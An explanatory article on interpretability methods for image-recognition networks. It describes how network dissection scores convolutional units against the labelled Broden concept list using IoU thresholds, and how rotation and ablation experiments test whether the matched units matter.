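# Network dissection and concept activation vectors: matching the inside of vision networks to lists of human concepts

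## Units, directions and labelled concepts in image-recognition networks

Network dissection and concept activation vectors are two methods for describing, in words people already use, what an image-recognition network has learned. Such a network is a computer program that takes in a photograph and scores it for each of a fixed set of categories, such as "zebra" or "kitchen". The program computes many thousands of intermediate numbers to get from the photograph to the scores, and these numbers have no labels. To find out whether the network recognizes zebras by their stripes, researchers have to work out what the intermediate numbers represent.

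Both methods compare the numbers inside a network with concepts, which are properties of images that people can name or show by examples, such as "striped" or "wheel". *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first method, and *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the second.

### From pixels to activation maps

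A digital image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel in black and white and three per pixel in colour. Connecting every one of these numbers to every output would require an impractical number of adjustable numbers. Fleuret calculates in the lecture *Convolutions* that a single layer connected this way would need almost 39 billion of them to turn a 256 by 256 colour image into another of the same size.

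A convolutional network needs far fewer because it uses small filters. A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. The computer lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and records the sum. Then it moves the filter one step and repeats the calculation with the same weights.

*Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook D2L, gives a small example. The image is six pixels high and eight wide, white (1) at the sides and black (0) in the middle four columns, so every row is 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1. The filter has two weights side by side, 1 and −1, so it subtracts from each pixel the one to its right. Every row of the output is 0 1 0 0 0 −1 0, with 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns to white, and 0 where neighbouring pixels are equal. If the image is turned on its side, the output is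 zero everywhere, because this filter detects only vertical edges.

The grid of outputs is an activation map. Each number in it records how strongly the filter responded at one place in the image. A layer of a real network applies dozens or hundreds of filters, producing a stack of maps, and each filter in the next layer works on the whole stack at once. A second-layer filter can combine a map of vertical edges with a map of horizontal ones to respond to corners. Most networks also set negative sums to zero before passing a map on. Without a step like this, the layers together could compute only one large weighted sum. With each layer, a single number in a map depends on a larger area of the original photograph, called its receptive field.

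One filter, together with the map it produces, is a unit. Papers also use "neuron", "channel" and "filter" for the same thing.

### How training sets the weights

The edge filter above was easy to write by hand because its purpose was known in advance. Nobody knows what several hundred filters in a fourth layer should respond to, so engineers let training set the weights. In the same chapter, D2L trains a filter from two random weights, using only the image and the desired output. After ten corrections, the weights are about 1.04 and −0.93, close to the handmade filter's 1 and −1.

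Training a full network works in the same way, except that the desired output is the category of each photograph. The labels need not include "striped". If a unit comes to respond to stripes, it does so because this helped tell the categories apart, and people find out only by examining the trained network.

Each correction relies on a gradient, which is a list of slopes. On a hillside, the gradient at a given spot consists of how steeply the ground rises to the east and how steeply it rises to the north, and a walker can use these two slopes to find the way down. In a network, each slope is the change in the output divided by a small increase in one number, with the other numbers held fixed. Suppose a layer has only two units, A and B. If raising A by 0.01 raises the zebra score by 0.03, and raising B by 0.01 lowers it by 0.01, the gradient is (3, −1).

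During training, the computer calculates the slope of the error for every weight and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, slopes like those in the zebra example can be used to examine the network, because they show what a score depends on near a particular image.

### Directions and linear classifiers

The two-unit layer can also be drawn on a sheet of paper, with the activation of A running from left to right and the activation of B from bottom to top. Each photograph is then a dot. Unit A on its own is an arrow pointing right. Any other arrow is a mixture, such as 0.6 of A plus 0.8 of B, and such a mixture is a direction. The gradient gives the effect of a small step in this direction: 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.0, so the zebra score rises by about the length of the step, even though increasing B alone lowers it.

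Suppose the dots for photographs of striped things gather towards the upper right and the dots for other photographs towards the lower left. A linear classifier separates the two groups with a straight line and classifies a new photograph as striped if its dot falls on the striped side. To do this, it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. The concept activation vector for "striped" is an arrow at right angles to the line, pointing towards the striped side.

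Real layers have far too many axes to draw, and papers count them differently. Bau and colleagues give each unit one axis, so the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, one of the networks they studied, has 256. Kim and colleagues give every position in every map its own axis. The maps in that layer measure 13 by 13, so they would count 43,264 axes.

One reason to study directions is that single units often seem to respond to several unrelated things. This is usually called *polysemanticity*, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) lists it among the main reasons for preferring directions to units.

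### The networks and their training images

A handful of networks recur throughout this literature, and most of them became known through the ImageNet challenge. The challenge ran every year from 2010 and asked entrants to recognise objects in a very large collection of photographs (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). According to *Academic competitions* (2023), entrants struggled with the scale for two years, until AlexNet sharply cut the error rate in the third.

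- **AlexNet**, from Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, has five convolutional layers and 60 million weights.
- **VGG**, from Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, uses very small filters, 3 by 3, in a network of 16 to 19 layers.
- **GoogLeNet**, from Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, has 22 layers and a design that holds down the amount of computation.
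- **ResNet**, from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, adds the input of each group of layers back to its output, a shortcut that made it possible to train as many as 152 layers.

Most of the training images come from two collections of photographs, ImageNet and Places. The version of ImageNet that Bau and colleagues used has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, mainly of objects. Places contains scenes such as kitchens, living rooms and coasts. One version has 2.4 million images in 205 categories, and another has 1.6 million in 365. These networks are now old, but their convolutional design is still current. D2L's *Convolutional Neural Networks* describes convolutional networks as a cornerstone of the field, alongside the later vision transformers.

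### Naming units by hand

Before 2017, researchers found out what a unit responds to by showing people the images that activated it most strongly. The most systematic attempt was *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), which compared two networks with the AlexNet design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on the 205 scene categories of Places. Scenes suited the purpose well because their parts have agreed names, such as the bed, lamp and walls of a bedroom, and the scene network had received no labels for those parts.

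To find which part of a photograph caused a strong activation, the researchers covered each image with a small patch at about 5,000 different positions and recorded how much the activation changed. In the last convolutional stage of the scene network, the area that affected the activation was on average 72 pixels across, compared with the 195 pixels the network's design allowed.

They then hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each unit, a worker looked at the 60 images that activated it most, cut down to the relevant regions, and described their common theme. The worker also marked the images that did not fit the theme and assigned it to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. To catch careless workers, the researchers included three images that obviously should be marked as not fitting. Workers used their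 own words because the researchers feared that a set dictionary would bias the answers or hide interesting properties.

About 60% of the units in each layer met Zhou and colleagues' threshold, which required more than 75% of the images to fit the theme. Early layers had more units for colours and lines, while later layers had more for objects and scenes. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage of the scene network, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, with each lamp unit responding to a particular kind of lamp. The ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs. The number of units for each type of object correlated more strongly with how useful the object is for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appears (0.54).

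In the same exercise, 115 of the 256 units did not detect any object. Zhou and colleagues suggested that training might have been incomplete or that those units might encode textures or parts of objects, but they could not tell which explanation was right. Workers saw only the images that activated a unit most strongly, so their descriptions did not cover what it does at moderate activation. The researchers also had to translate the workers' free descriptions by hand into a labelled database's categories before comparing them with its object counts, so this comparison still relied on a fixed vocabulary.

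The more immediate problem was the amount of human work involved. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) points out that human evaluation does not scale to networks like ResNet. The last group of layers in the 152-layer ResNet outputs 2,048 maps, one per unit. At 60 images per unit, people would have to look at nearly 123,000 images for that one layer, compared with about 15,000 for the last layer of AlexNet.

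### Whether single units are the right thing to name

Hand annotation assumes that a unit is a sensible thing to describe. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already disputed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network had not trained on and found that those activating a given unit most had an evident theme. So did the images that most activated a random direction, which is a mixture of all the units in arbitrary proportions. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared diagonal straight strokes, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results with photographs.

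From this they concluded that the units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning is in the whole space of activations. If that is right, a catalogue of units describes the layer along one arbitrary set of axes out of infinitely many.

The evidence for this broad claim was thin. The researchers judged rows of images by eye and did not count how many units or directions failed to show a theme, and people are quick to find a theme in a dozen similar pictures. There is still good reason to take the claim seriously, because each layer passes weighted sums of its units to the next, so the network can use a direction as easily as a unit. The Mechanical Turk workers never saw a random direction, so their results can't show whether random directions are as interpretable as units. Testing that required scoring both on the same scale, which Bau and colleagues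 eventually did. When they mixed the units of a layer at random, most of the matches with named concepts disappeared.

### Two questions for a trained network

Network dissection finds which concept on a list of 1,197 best matches each unit. It calculates the match from images in which people have already marked where each concept appears, instead of relying on human workers to judge it. A unit that matches none of the concepts well enough gets no label.

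In the method of Kim and colleagues, an analyst first chooses a concept and a category, such as stripes and zebras, and then tests whether the concept affects the network's score for the category. The analyst supplies example images of the concept, and in some of the paper's experiments 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. The method tests for influence on the output, whereas a match in network dissection shows only that a unit is active where the concept appears. The analyst is not limited to a standard list of concepts, but can test only for concepts that someone has thought of.

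Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that matches an understandable concept will score badly if their images don't include that concept. Kim and colleagues describe interpretation as translating from the network's space of activations into a space of human concepts, and accept that the translation will be incomplete on both sides.

A longer list would help with concepts that were simply left out, but it would help less with a difficulty that Zhou and colleagues raised in 2014. They observed that eyes, nose and mouth are the parts of a face that have names, but the parts that matter for recognising a face may be different and may have no names. An unlabelled unit could reflect a gap in the list, a pattern with no name, a fragment of something spread over many units, or nothing coherent. It is unclear how much of what a network has learned lies outside any list that people draw up beforehand,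 or how anyone could tell.

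## How network dissection scores a unit against a list of concepts

Bau and colleagues built the list of 1,197 concepts by merging five existing collections of labelled images into one probe dataset of 63,305 images. They called it Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled".

### The Broden list

| Category | Average images per concept | Concepts | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
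| Objects | 491 | 584 | Pascal-Context and ADE |
| Scenes | 38 | 468 | ADE |
| Parts | 854 | 234 | Pascal-Part and ADE |
| Textures | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Materials | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Colours | 59,250 | 11 | computed automatically |

People outlined the exact pixels of objects, parts and materials. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole photograph, so every pixel of a kitchen photograph counts as "kitchen", including the pixels of a cat on the floor. Colour labels come from a program in the code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released. It gives each pixel one of eleven English colour names, using probabilities that other researchers had derived from Google Images.

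The five collections often use different words for the same thing. Bau and colleagues merged labels that shared a synonym and dropped distinctions of position. A black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" therefore has three labels in Broden: "cat", "leg" and "black". Some of the merging depended on a programmer's judgement that two words, such as "kerb" and "curb", mean the same thing.

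The researchers also blocked 29 synonyms that were too general. The collections list "machine" as a synonym for car, "throne" for toilet and "wheel" for bicycle, and merging concepts that share such names would have combined bicycles with the wheels of cars. The words were blocked only as synonyms, so "wheel" is still a concept in its own right. Finally, the researchers removed every concept with fewer than 10 images.

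The code has an entry meant to rename ADE's "windowpane" as "window", but it misspells the original label as "windopane" and has no effect. So "windowpane" still appears as the best match for two units on MIT's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a page of results for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet trained on Places.

The six categories in the table add up to 1,376 concepts, 179 more than the total of 1,197. The code suggests that the sum is higher because some concepts belong to more than one category and are counted in each. Objects, parts, materials and textures share one list of names, so a word that one collection uses for an object and another uses for a part becomes a single concept in two categories. "Food" is probably an example, as an object in ADE and a material in OpenSurfaces. The code also assigns each concept a "primary category", the one in which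 it covers the most area, which would be unnecessary if every concept had only one category. It is an inference that such words account for all 179.

The code adds a suffix to scene and colour names to keep them separate from other concepts. "Skyscraper" therefore counts as two of the 1,197 concepts, one for the outlined building and one for the whole photograph, and the MIT page lists units for both.

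### Scoring one unit

Network dissection treats each unit as an attempt to outline one concept, and grades the attempt. The network needs no further training.

The computer first runs every Broden image through the network and stores the activation maps. Each unit needs its own threshold, because one may peak at 3 and its neighbour at 60. To set it, the computer pools the unit's activations from every position in every image and finds the value that only the top 0.5% exceed. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, where the maps are 13 by 13, each unit has about 10.7 million activations across Broden, and about 53,500 exceed the threshold. That is less than one position per image on average, but a unit that responds to cars may have many in a street scene and none in a kitchen.

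A 13 by 13 map is far coarser than the outlines people drew, so the computer enlarges it. It places each activation at the centre of its receptive field and fills in the pixels between by bilinear interpolation, which is a weighted average of the nearest values. A pixel halfway between an 8 and a 4 gets a 6. The computer then keeps the pixels that reach the unit's threshold, and these form a mask of the unit's active area. If the threshold is 5, the mask extends three quarters of the way from the 8 to the 4.

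Next, the computer compares the mask with the labelled pixels of each concept. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| ÷ Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

x is an image, M(x) is the unit's mask for it, and L(x) is the set of pixels labeled with the concept. The bars mean "number of pixels in". The top line counts the pixels in both the mask and the label, and the bottom line counts the pixels in at least one of them. Network dissection sums each count over the images before dividing, so images with large areas of the concept affect the score more than those with small areas.

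Bau and colleagues score each concept only on images that have at least one label from the same category. OpenSurfaces, for example, contributes only material labels, so if one of its photographs shows a stove, Broden has no outline of the stove. If that photograph were included, a stove unit's correct response to the stove would count as an error. Leaving out such images can raise a score but never lower it, because they contain none of the concept's labelled area, so the only thing removed is the unit's activity there. Hand-made labels leave gaps like this. When Bau and colleagues updated the method in 2020, they replaced those labels with the output of a network trained to outline objects, with 1,825 concepts.

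After scoring the unit against all the concepts, the computer keeps the one with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept only, even if other concepts also score above 0.04. The procedure takes about 40 minutes for one layer of AlexNet, according to the notes Bau and colleagues supply with the code.

### How little overlap a detector needs

An IoU of 0.04 is a low threshold. Suppose a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels, a concept covers 1%, and the two overlap on 0.1%. Together they cover 0.5 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.4%, so the IoU is 0.1 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.07. The unit counts as a detector, although only a fifth of its active area lies on the concept and it misses nine tenths of the concept.

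The overlap that a unit needs depends on the size of the concept. If the unit is active on a share *a* of the pixels and the concept covers a share *g*, the overlap has to be more than 0.04 × (*a* + *g*) ÷ 1.04. For a unit that is active on 0.5% of the pixels, this gives the following minimums:

| Concept covers | Share of the unit's active area that must lie on the concept | Share of the concept that the unit must cover |
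|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 4% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 4.6% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 11.5% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 42% | 4.2% |
| 12.5% | 100% | 4% |

What a label implies about a unit therefore depends on the size of the concept. Much of a unit's active area must fall on a large concept for the unit to get that label, but with a small concept, more than nine tenths of the active area can lie elsewhere.

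The cut-off is still well above what chance would produce. If a unit's active area fell at random, about 1% of it would overlap a concept that covers 1% of the pixels, and the expected IoU would be about 0.003. For a concept of any size, the expected IoU stays below the unit's active share of 0.005, which is an eighth of the cut-off. But a high score by chance becomes more likely when the computer picks the best of 1,197 scores, especially with concepts that appear in only ten or twenty photographs.

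### Counting unique detectors

Bau and colleagues describe a whole layer by counting its unique detectors, the different concepts that at least one of its units detects. In the AlexNet layer on MIT's page, 102 of the 256 units pass the cut-off, and they cover 64 concepts. Six of these units detect grass and five detect trees, so together they add two to the count. The two kinds of skyscraper count separately, so the 64 concepts correspond to 63 different words.

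Most scores are low. The best unit in the layer, a car detector, reaches 0.19, and only 16 units reach 0.10 after rounding. Scores in later networks can be higher. In the longer version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues point to bus and airplane detectors above 0.25 in ResNet and in DenseNet, another deep convolutional network.

Zhou and colleagues prefer the number of unique detectors to the number of matching units because it reflects how varied the concepts are. A layer of 256 grass detectors would have a count of 1. But the count depends on the size of the layer, since the 2,048 units at the end of ResNet have more chances to match a concept than AlexNet's 256. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report the count divided by the number of units.

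### Concepts that are too large or too small

The activation threshold and the IoU cut-off together make some concepts impossible to detect. The overlap between a unit's active area and a concept's labelled area can't be larger than the smaller area, and their union can't be smaller than the larger one. The highest possible IoU is therefore the smaller area divided by the larger, and a concept can't be detected if that ratio is below the cut-off.

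A unit that is active on 0.5% of the pixels can score 0.04 or more only on concepts that cover between 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels. A concept that covers 12.5% scores at most 0.5 ÷ 12.5 = 0.04, when the unit's whole active area lies on the concept. A concept that covers 0.02% scores at most 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04, when the unit covers every pixel of it. These limits are approximate because the computer fixes the 0.5% on the small activation map, and enlarging the map can change the share slightly.

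Restricting the images by category changes the limits, because the unit's active share and the concept's share are then measured only over the images that count. A unit that is active on 0.5% of all pixels may be active on 3% of the pixels in texture photographs and 0.1% of the pixels in photographs with object labels. A concept has to cover between 0.04 and 25 times the unit's active share in the images that count. For this unit, that means 0.12% to 75% of the pixels in texture photographs and 0.004% to 2.5% of the pixels in photographs with object labels.

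Rare scenes benefit most from counting only the images that have a scene label. Every unit has to be active on 0.5% of the pixels in Broden, but ten photographs make up only 0.016% of the dataset. If all the images counted, a scene with ten photographs would fall below the lower limit even for a unit that was active across all ten, because most of the unit's active pixels would have to be in other images. But only about 17,800 images have a scene label (468 scenes with 38 photographs each), and ten photographs are 0.056% of those. If the unit is still active on 0.5% of the pixels in those images, the highest possible score is 0.11.

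Small, rare objects remain difficult. An object that fills a tenth of each of ten photographs covers the same area as one whole photograph. ADE alone contributes about 17,800 photographs with both object and scene labels, so the object covers less than 0.006% of the pixels that count. The object can pass only if the unit is much less active than usual in photographs with object labels.

The restriction has no effect on colours, because every image has colour labels. Each pixel is assigned one of eleven colours, so the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels. A unit that responded only to a colour of that size would score at most 0.055, and a colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels could never be a label. Only one of the 102 detectors on the MIT page is for a colour, red. It scores 0.08, which is possible only if red covers about 6% of the pixels or less.

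Large objects may have the same problem. Walls and skies fill much of the space in photographs of rooms and streets. None of the 256 units on the MIT page has "wall" as its best match, and the best unit for "sky" falls just short of 0.04. The size limit could explain both results, but it is also possible that the network has no unit for walls.

### What happens when the thresholds change

Zhou and colleagues tested the activation threshold on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained on 205 scene categories, by varying the share of activations counted as active from 0.25% to 4%. They found fewer objects when the share was below 0.5%, and more units received general labels such as colours and textures when it was higher. For example, one unit matches paintings and another matches horses at 0.5%, but the best match for both is brown at a looser threshold.

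Zhou and colleagues chose the tight threshold because it reveals the specific things a unit responds to. This is reasonable, because "horse" is more informative than "brown" about a unit that responds most strongly to horses. But the method reports only one label, even though each is accurate at a different level of activation.

The size limits also explain some of the change. At an active share of 0.25%, no concept that covers more than 6.25% of the pixels can pass, which rules out the average colour. At 4%, the limit rises to 100%, and a colour that covers 9% of the pixels could score up to 0.44. Loosening the threshold therefore both makes large concepts eligible and brings in weaker responses, and the test does not separate the two effects.

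Bau and colleagues reply that changing the IoU cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the order of the networks the same. This supports comparisons between networks that have gone through the same procedure, but it doesn't justify treating the number of detectors as the number of concepts a layer has learned. Based on the scores on the MIT page, lowering the cut-off from 0.04 to 0.035 would give the AlexNet layer 118 detectors and 70 concepts, adding "sky", "floor", "street" and "lamp", among others. Raising it to 0.045 would give the layer 90 detectors and 57 concepts, and "waterfall", "supermarket" and "pool table" would be gone.

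## What network dissection found, and whether the matched units matter

A label from network dissection means that a unit is active where a concept appears. The label helps explain the network only if single units match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of units do, and if the network uses the unit for something related to the label. The first condition is true of the networks in the early studies, though apparently not of every newer design. The second is only partly true. Removing a unit usually harms the recognition of a few categories, but the label often describes only part of what the unit responds to.

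### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues compared two hypotheses about why units match concepts. One is that most directions in a layer match nameable concepts, so units do too because every unit is a direction. This was the default view, since Szegedy and colleagues had found random mixtures of units as easy to interpret as the units themselves. If this is right, replacing the units with random mixtures should leave the number of matches about the same. The other hypothesis is that matches are unusual and training lines concepts up with single units, in which case the number should fall.

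The researchers made the mixtures by rotating the layer's axes. In the two-unit layer drawn on paper, this means turning both axes about the origin while the dots stay in place. One new axis might be 0.6 of A plus 0.8 of B, and the other would then be 0.6 of B minus 0.8 of A. The photographs keep their positions relative to each other, so the layer loses no information.

Bau and colleagues ran the test on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 205 scene categories. A random rotation makes each new axis a mixture of all 256 units. The squares of the weights in a mixture add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16. They ran network dissection on the 256 mixtures as if they were units, and found 80% fewer unique detectors than in the original layer. When they tried partial rotations, they found fewer unique detectors the more they turned the axes.

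In the longer version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each on an AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories and one trained on ImageNet. Both networks lost detectors. The scene network lost more, which the researchers attributed to its having more to begin with.

Rotation does not make the layer any less useful for classifying images. If the lower layers compute f(x) and the upper layers compute g, the upper layers can undo a rotation Q by first applying the reverse rotation Qᵀ, which gives the original output: g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)). Zhou and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training works with rotated axes. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet that classified 50.3% of scenes correctly, then reset and retrained the layers above them. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with rotated ones. A network can therefore be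 just as accurate with far fewer nameable units.

Results from the rotated layer may also help explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw themes in random directions. One random mixture looked like a consistent head detector in the images that activated it most, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit for heads. The test covered only random mixtures, and a mixture fitted to a concept may do better than any single unit.

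### Why the units' own axes are special

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), Godfrey, Brown and colleagues traced the effect to ReLU, the step that separately sets each unit's sum to zero if it is negative. Suppose unit A is 3 and unit B is −1 before this step. Mixing 0.6 of A with 0.8 of B gives 1.0, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If ReLU is applied first, B becomes 0 and the same mixture gives 1.8. The researchers proved that, among reversible mixtures, the order makes no difference only for those that reorder the units or multiply each by a positive number. ReLU therefore singles out the units' own axes, while a layer without it has no built-in special axes.

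They tested the idea by repeating the rotation on three networks trained on ImageNet. The share of interpretable units fell in a standard 50-layer ResNet, as it had in AlexNet. It did not fall in a ResNet without the ReLU at the end of each group of layers, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no activation function at that point. Both networks without this activation function had far fewer concept-matching units before the rotation.

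For such layers, the old claim that units are no better than random directions seems right. Three networks are a small sample, but the modified ResNet is a fairly direct test because it differs from the standard one mainly in the missing step. Anyone dissecting a newer network should check what kind of layer the units come from before assuming they are the natural things to name.

### Where different concepts appear

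Zhou and colleagues compared network dissection's labels with human descriptions of units in the scene-trained AlexNet. They showed workers on Mechanical Turk 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a word or phrase described most of them. The workers did not know whether the phrase came from another person or from network dissection. The comparison covers only units with a human-written description that other workers had accepted.

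| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with an accepted description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Workers approved the human phrase | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Workers approved the dissection label | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

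Colours and textures make up nearly all the describable units in the first layer, while objects make up more than half in the last. Network dissection showed the same general trend, and its labels were most reliable for objects in late layers. In the last layer, workers approved 75% of its labels for object units. For texture units in that layer, they approved only 39% of its labels, compared with 96% of the human phrases. Some disagreements were about how to describe the same pattern. For example, people called one unit in the fourth layer a window detector, while the method labelled it "chequered".

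### Comparing architectures and training

Zhou and colleagues found that ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The researchers read this as a sign that depth helps, but layer width matters too, because VGG comes first when the count is divided by the number of units.

To study width separately, the researchers removed AlexNet's final fully connected layers and tripled the last convolutional layer to 768 units. Accuracy changed by about half a percentage point, but the number of unique detectors rose clearly. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few more. AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts than this, more concepts may not help it classify scenes, or the extra units may have responded to things that were not on the list.

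Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues argue that this is because a scene contains several objects, so detecting them helps a network recognise the scene. The make-up of the Broden list may also favour networks trained on scenes.

Networks trained without human labels had a different mix of detectors. The researchers examined 12 self-supervised networks, which learned from tasks where the images themselves supply the answers, such as putting the pieces of a picture back in order, predicting the sound that goes with a video frame and restoring colour to grey images. Most had many texture detectors and few object detectors. The detectors also depended on the task. The colouring network, which saw only grey images, had almost no colour detectors, and the sound network had some detectors for people and cars. A network trained to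 write captions, where the supervision is human language, had many object detectors.

Other experiments changed the training of a single AlexNet:

- **Random starting weights** made little difference. Three repeats had similar numbers of detectors.
- **Batch normalisation**, which rescales each unit's output during training to a standard average and spread, sharply reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. The researchers suspect that it makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training.
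- **Removing dropout**, the practice of switching off random units during training, led to more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.
- **Training for longer** brought out object and part detectors after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each. Some units changed their label on the way. One detected roads before it detected cars.

The batch normalisation result doesn't carry over simply to other designs, because ResNet uses batch normalisation and still has the most unique detectors.

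Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a network trained on one collection by continuing its training on the other. From ImageNet to Places, 139 of the 256 units kept their concept, and in the other direction 135 did. Of the 117 that changed between ImageNet and Places, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with a similar colour. One unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls. This suggests that a unit's label can change completely while much of the visual pattern it responds to stays the same.

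Bau and colleagues also found that networks with more object detectors tended to provide better features for a new task, recognising 40 kinds of human action. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, objected that this compares absolute counts across networks of different sizes and depths. Larger networks could have both more detectors and better accuracy without one causing the other. The supervised and self-supervised networks also form two separate clusters, and a gap between two clusters can produce a correlation by itself. The best network on the task was a ResNet trained on ImageNet, although the same architecture trained on Places had more object detectors.

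### The 2020 study of VGG-16

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied the updated method, in which a network outlines the concepts, to a 16-layer VGG trained on 365 scene categories. They counted a unit as active on its top 1% of positions, up from 0.5%, and kept the IoU cut-off at 0.04.

The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. That is 93 of the 1,825 concepts on the list, or about 5%. More than 93 units passed the cut-off, because several concepts, including "airplane" and "head", matched more than one unit.

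The layer matched only 5% of the whole list, but it matched 15% of the 335 objects and about half of the 25 materials. Most of the other concepts are parts, and most of those are artificial, because the researchers added the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object as four separate concepts. The layer also now matched 8 of the 11 colours, probably because of the new threshold. With 1% of positions active, a concept can cover up to 25% of the pixels and still count as a match, which is twice the old limit.

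Unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%. None of the training categories was "airplane", although five had to do with aviation, such as "runway" and "hangar". To check the label on new photographs, Bau and colleagues used ImageNet, which has two airplane classes, and sorted its images by whether the unit's peak activation exceeded 23.4. This separated airplanes from everything else with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on other images, so guessing would give 50%. A network trained only to name places had evidently developed a usable signal for airplanes. The test did not show whether the network relied on such signals, a question other researchers had already disputed.

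### Removing units from a classifier

The usual way to find out what a unit contributes is ablation, which means setting its output to zero and measuring what the network then does worse. Morcos and colleagues used it to test whether units that respond mainly to one class of images are especially important. They measured a unit's selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. If a unit averages 6 on zebras and 2 on everything else, its selectivity is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

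A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm done by removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on studying highly selective units may be misleading.

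This does not apply directly to network dissection, as the researchers noted, because they measured selectivity for output classes, not for features such as wheels. A wheel unit responds to cars, bicycles and tractors, so it could match its concept perfectly and still have low class selectivity.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They agreed that removing one unit barely affects overall accuracy, whether or not the unit is selective, but argued that the average hides large losses in particular categories. In an AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. With so many categories, a 23-point loss in one lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

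For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that one unit lowered accuracy on some category by over 10 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall category by 50 points. Removing more selective units did more harm when harm was measured by the worst-hit category instead of the average. Removing units with a higher IoU also did more harm, but the relationship was weaker.

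Picking the worst of 365 results will always turn up some loss, so these figures need a comparison. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer and removed random directions instead of units, and the worst losses were smaller. They also tested whether a unit's IoU scores for all the Broden concepts could predict which category would lose the most when the unit was removed. A simple classifier using these scores was right for only 38.7% of the units in networks it had not seen, but that is far above chance with hundreds of possible categories, and about the same as a classifier using class selectivity.

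Bau and colleagues carried the approach further in 2020 with the "ski resort" category. For each unit of VGG's last convolutional layer, they measured how much its removal hurt the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed units in groups, without any retraining:

| Units left in the layer | Accuracy for ski resorts (guessing gives 50%) |
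|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

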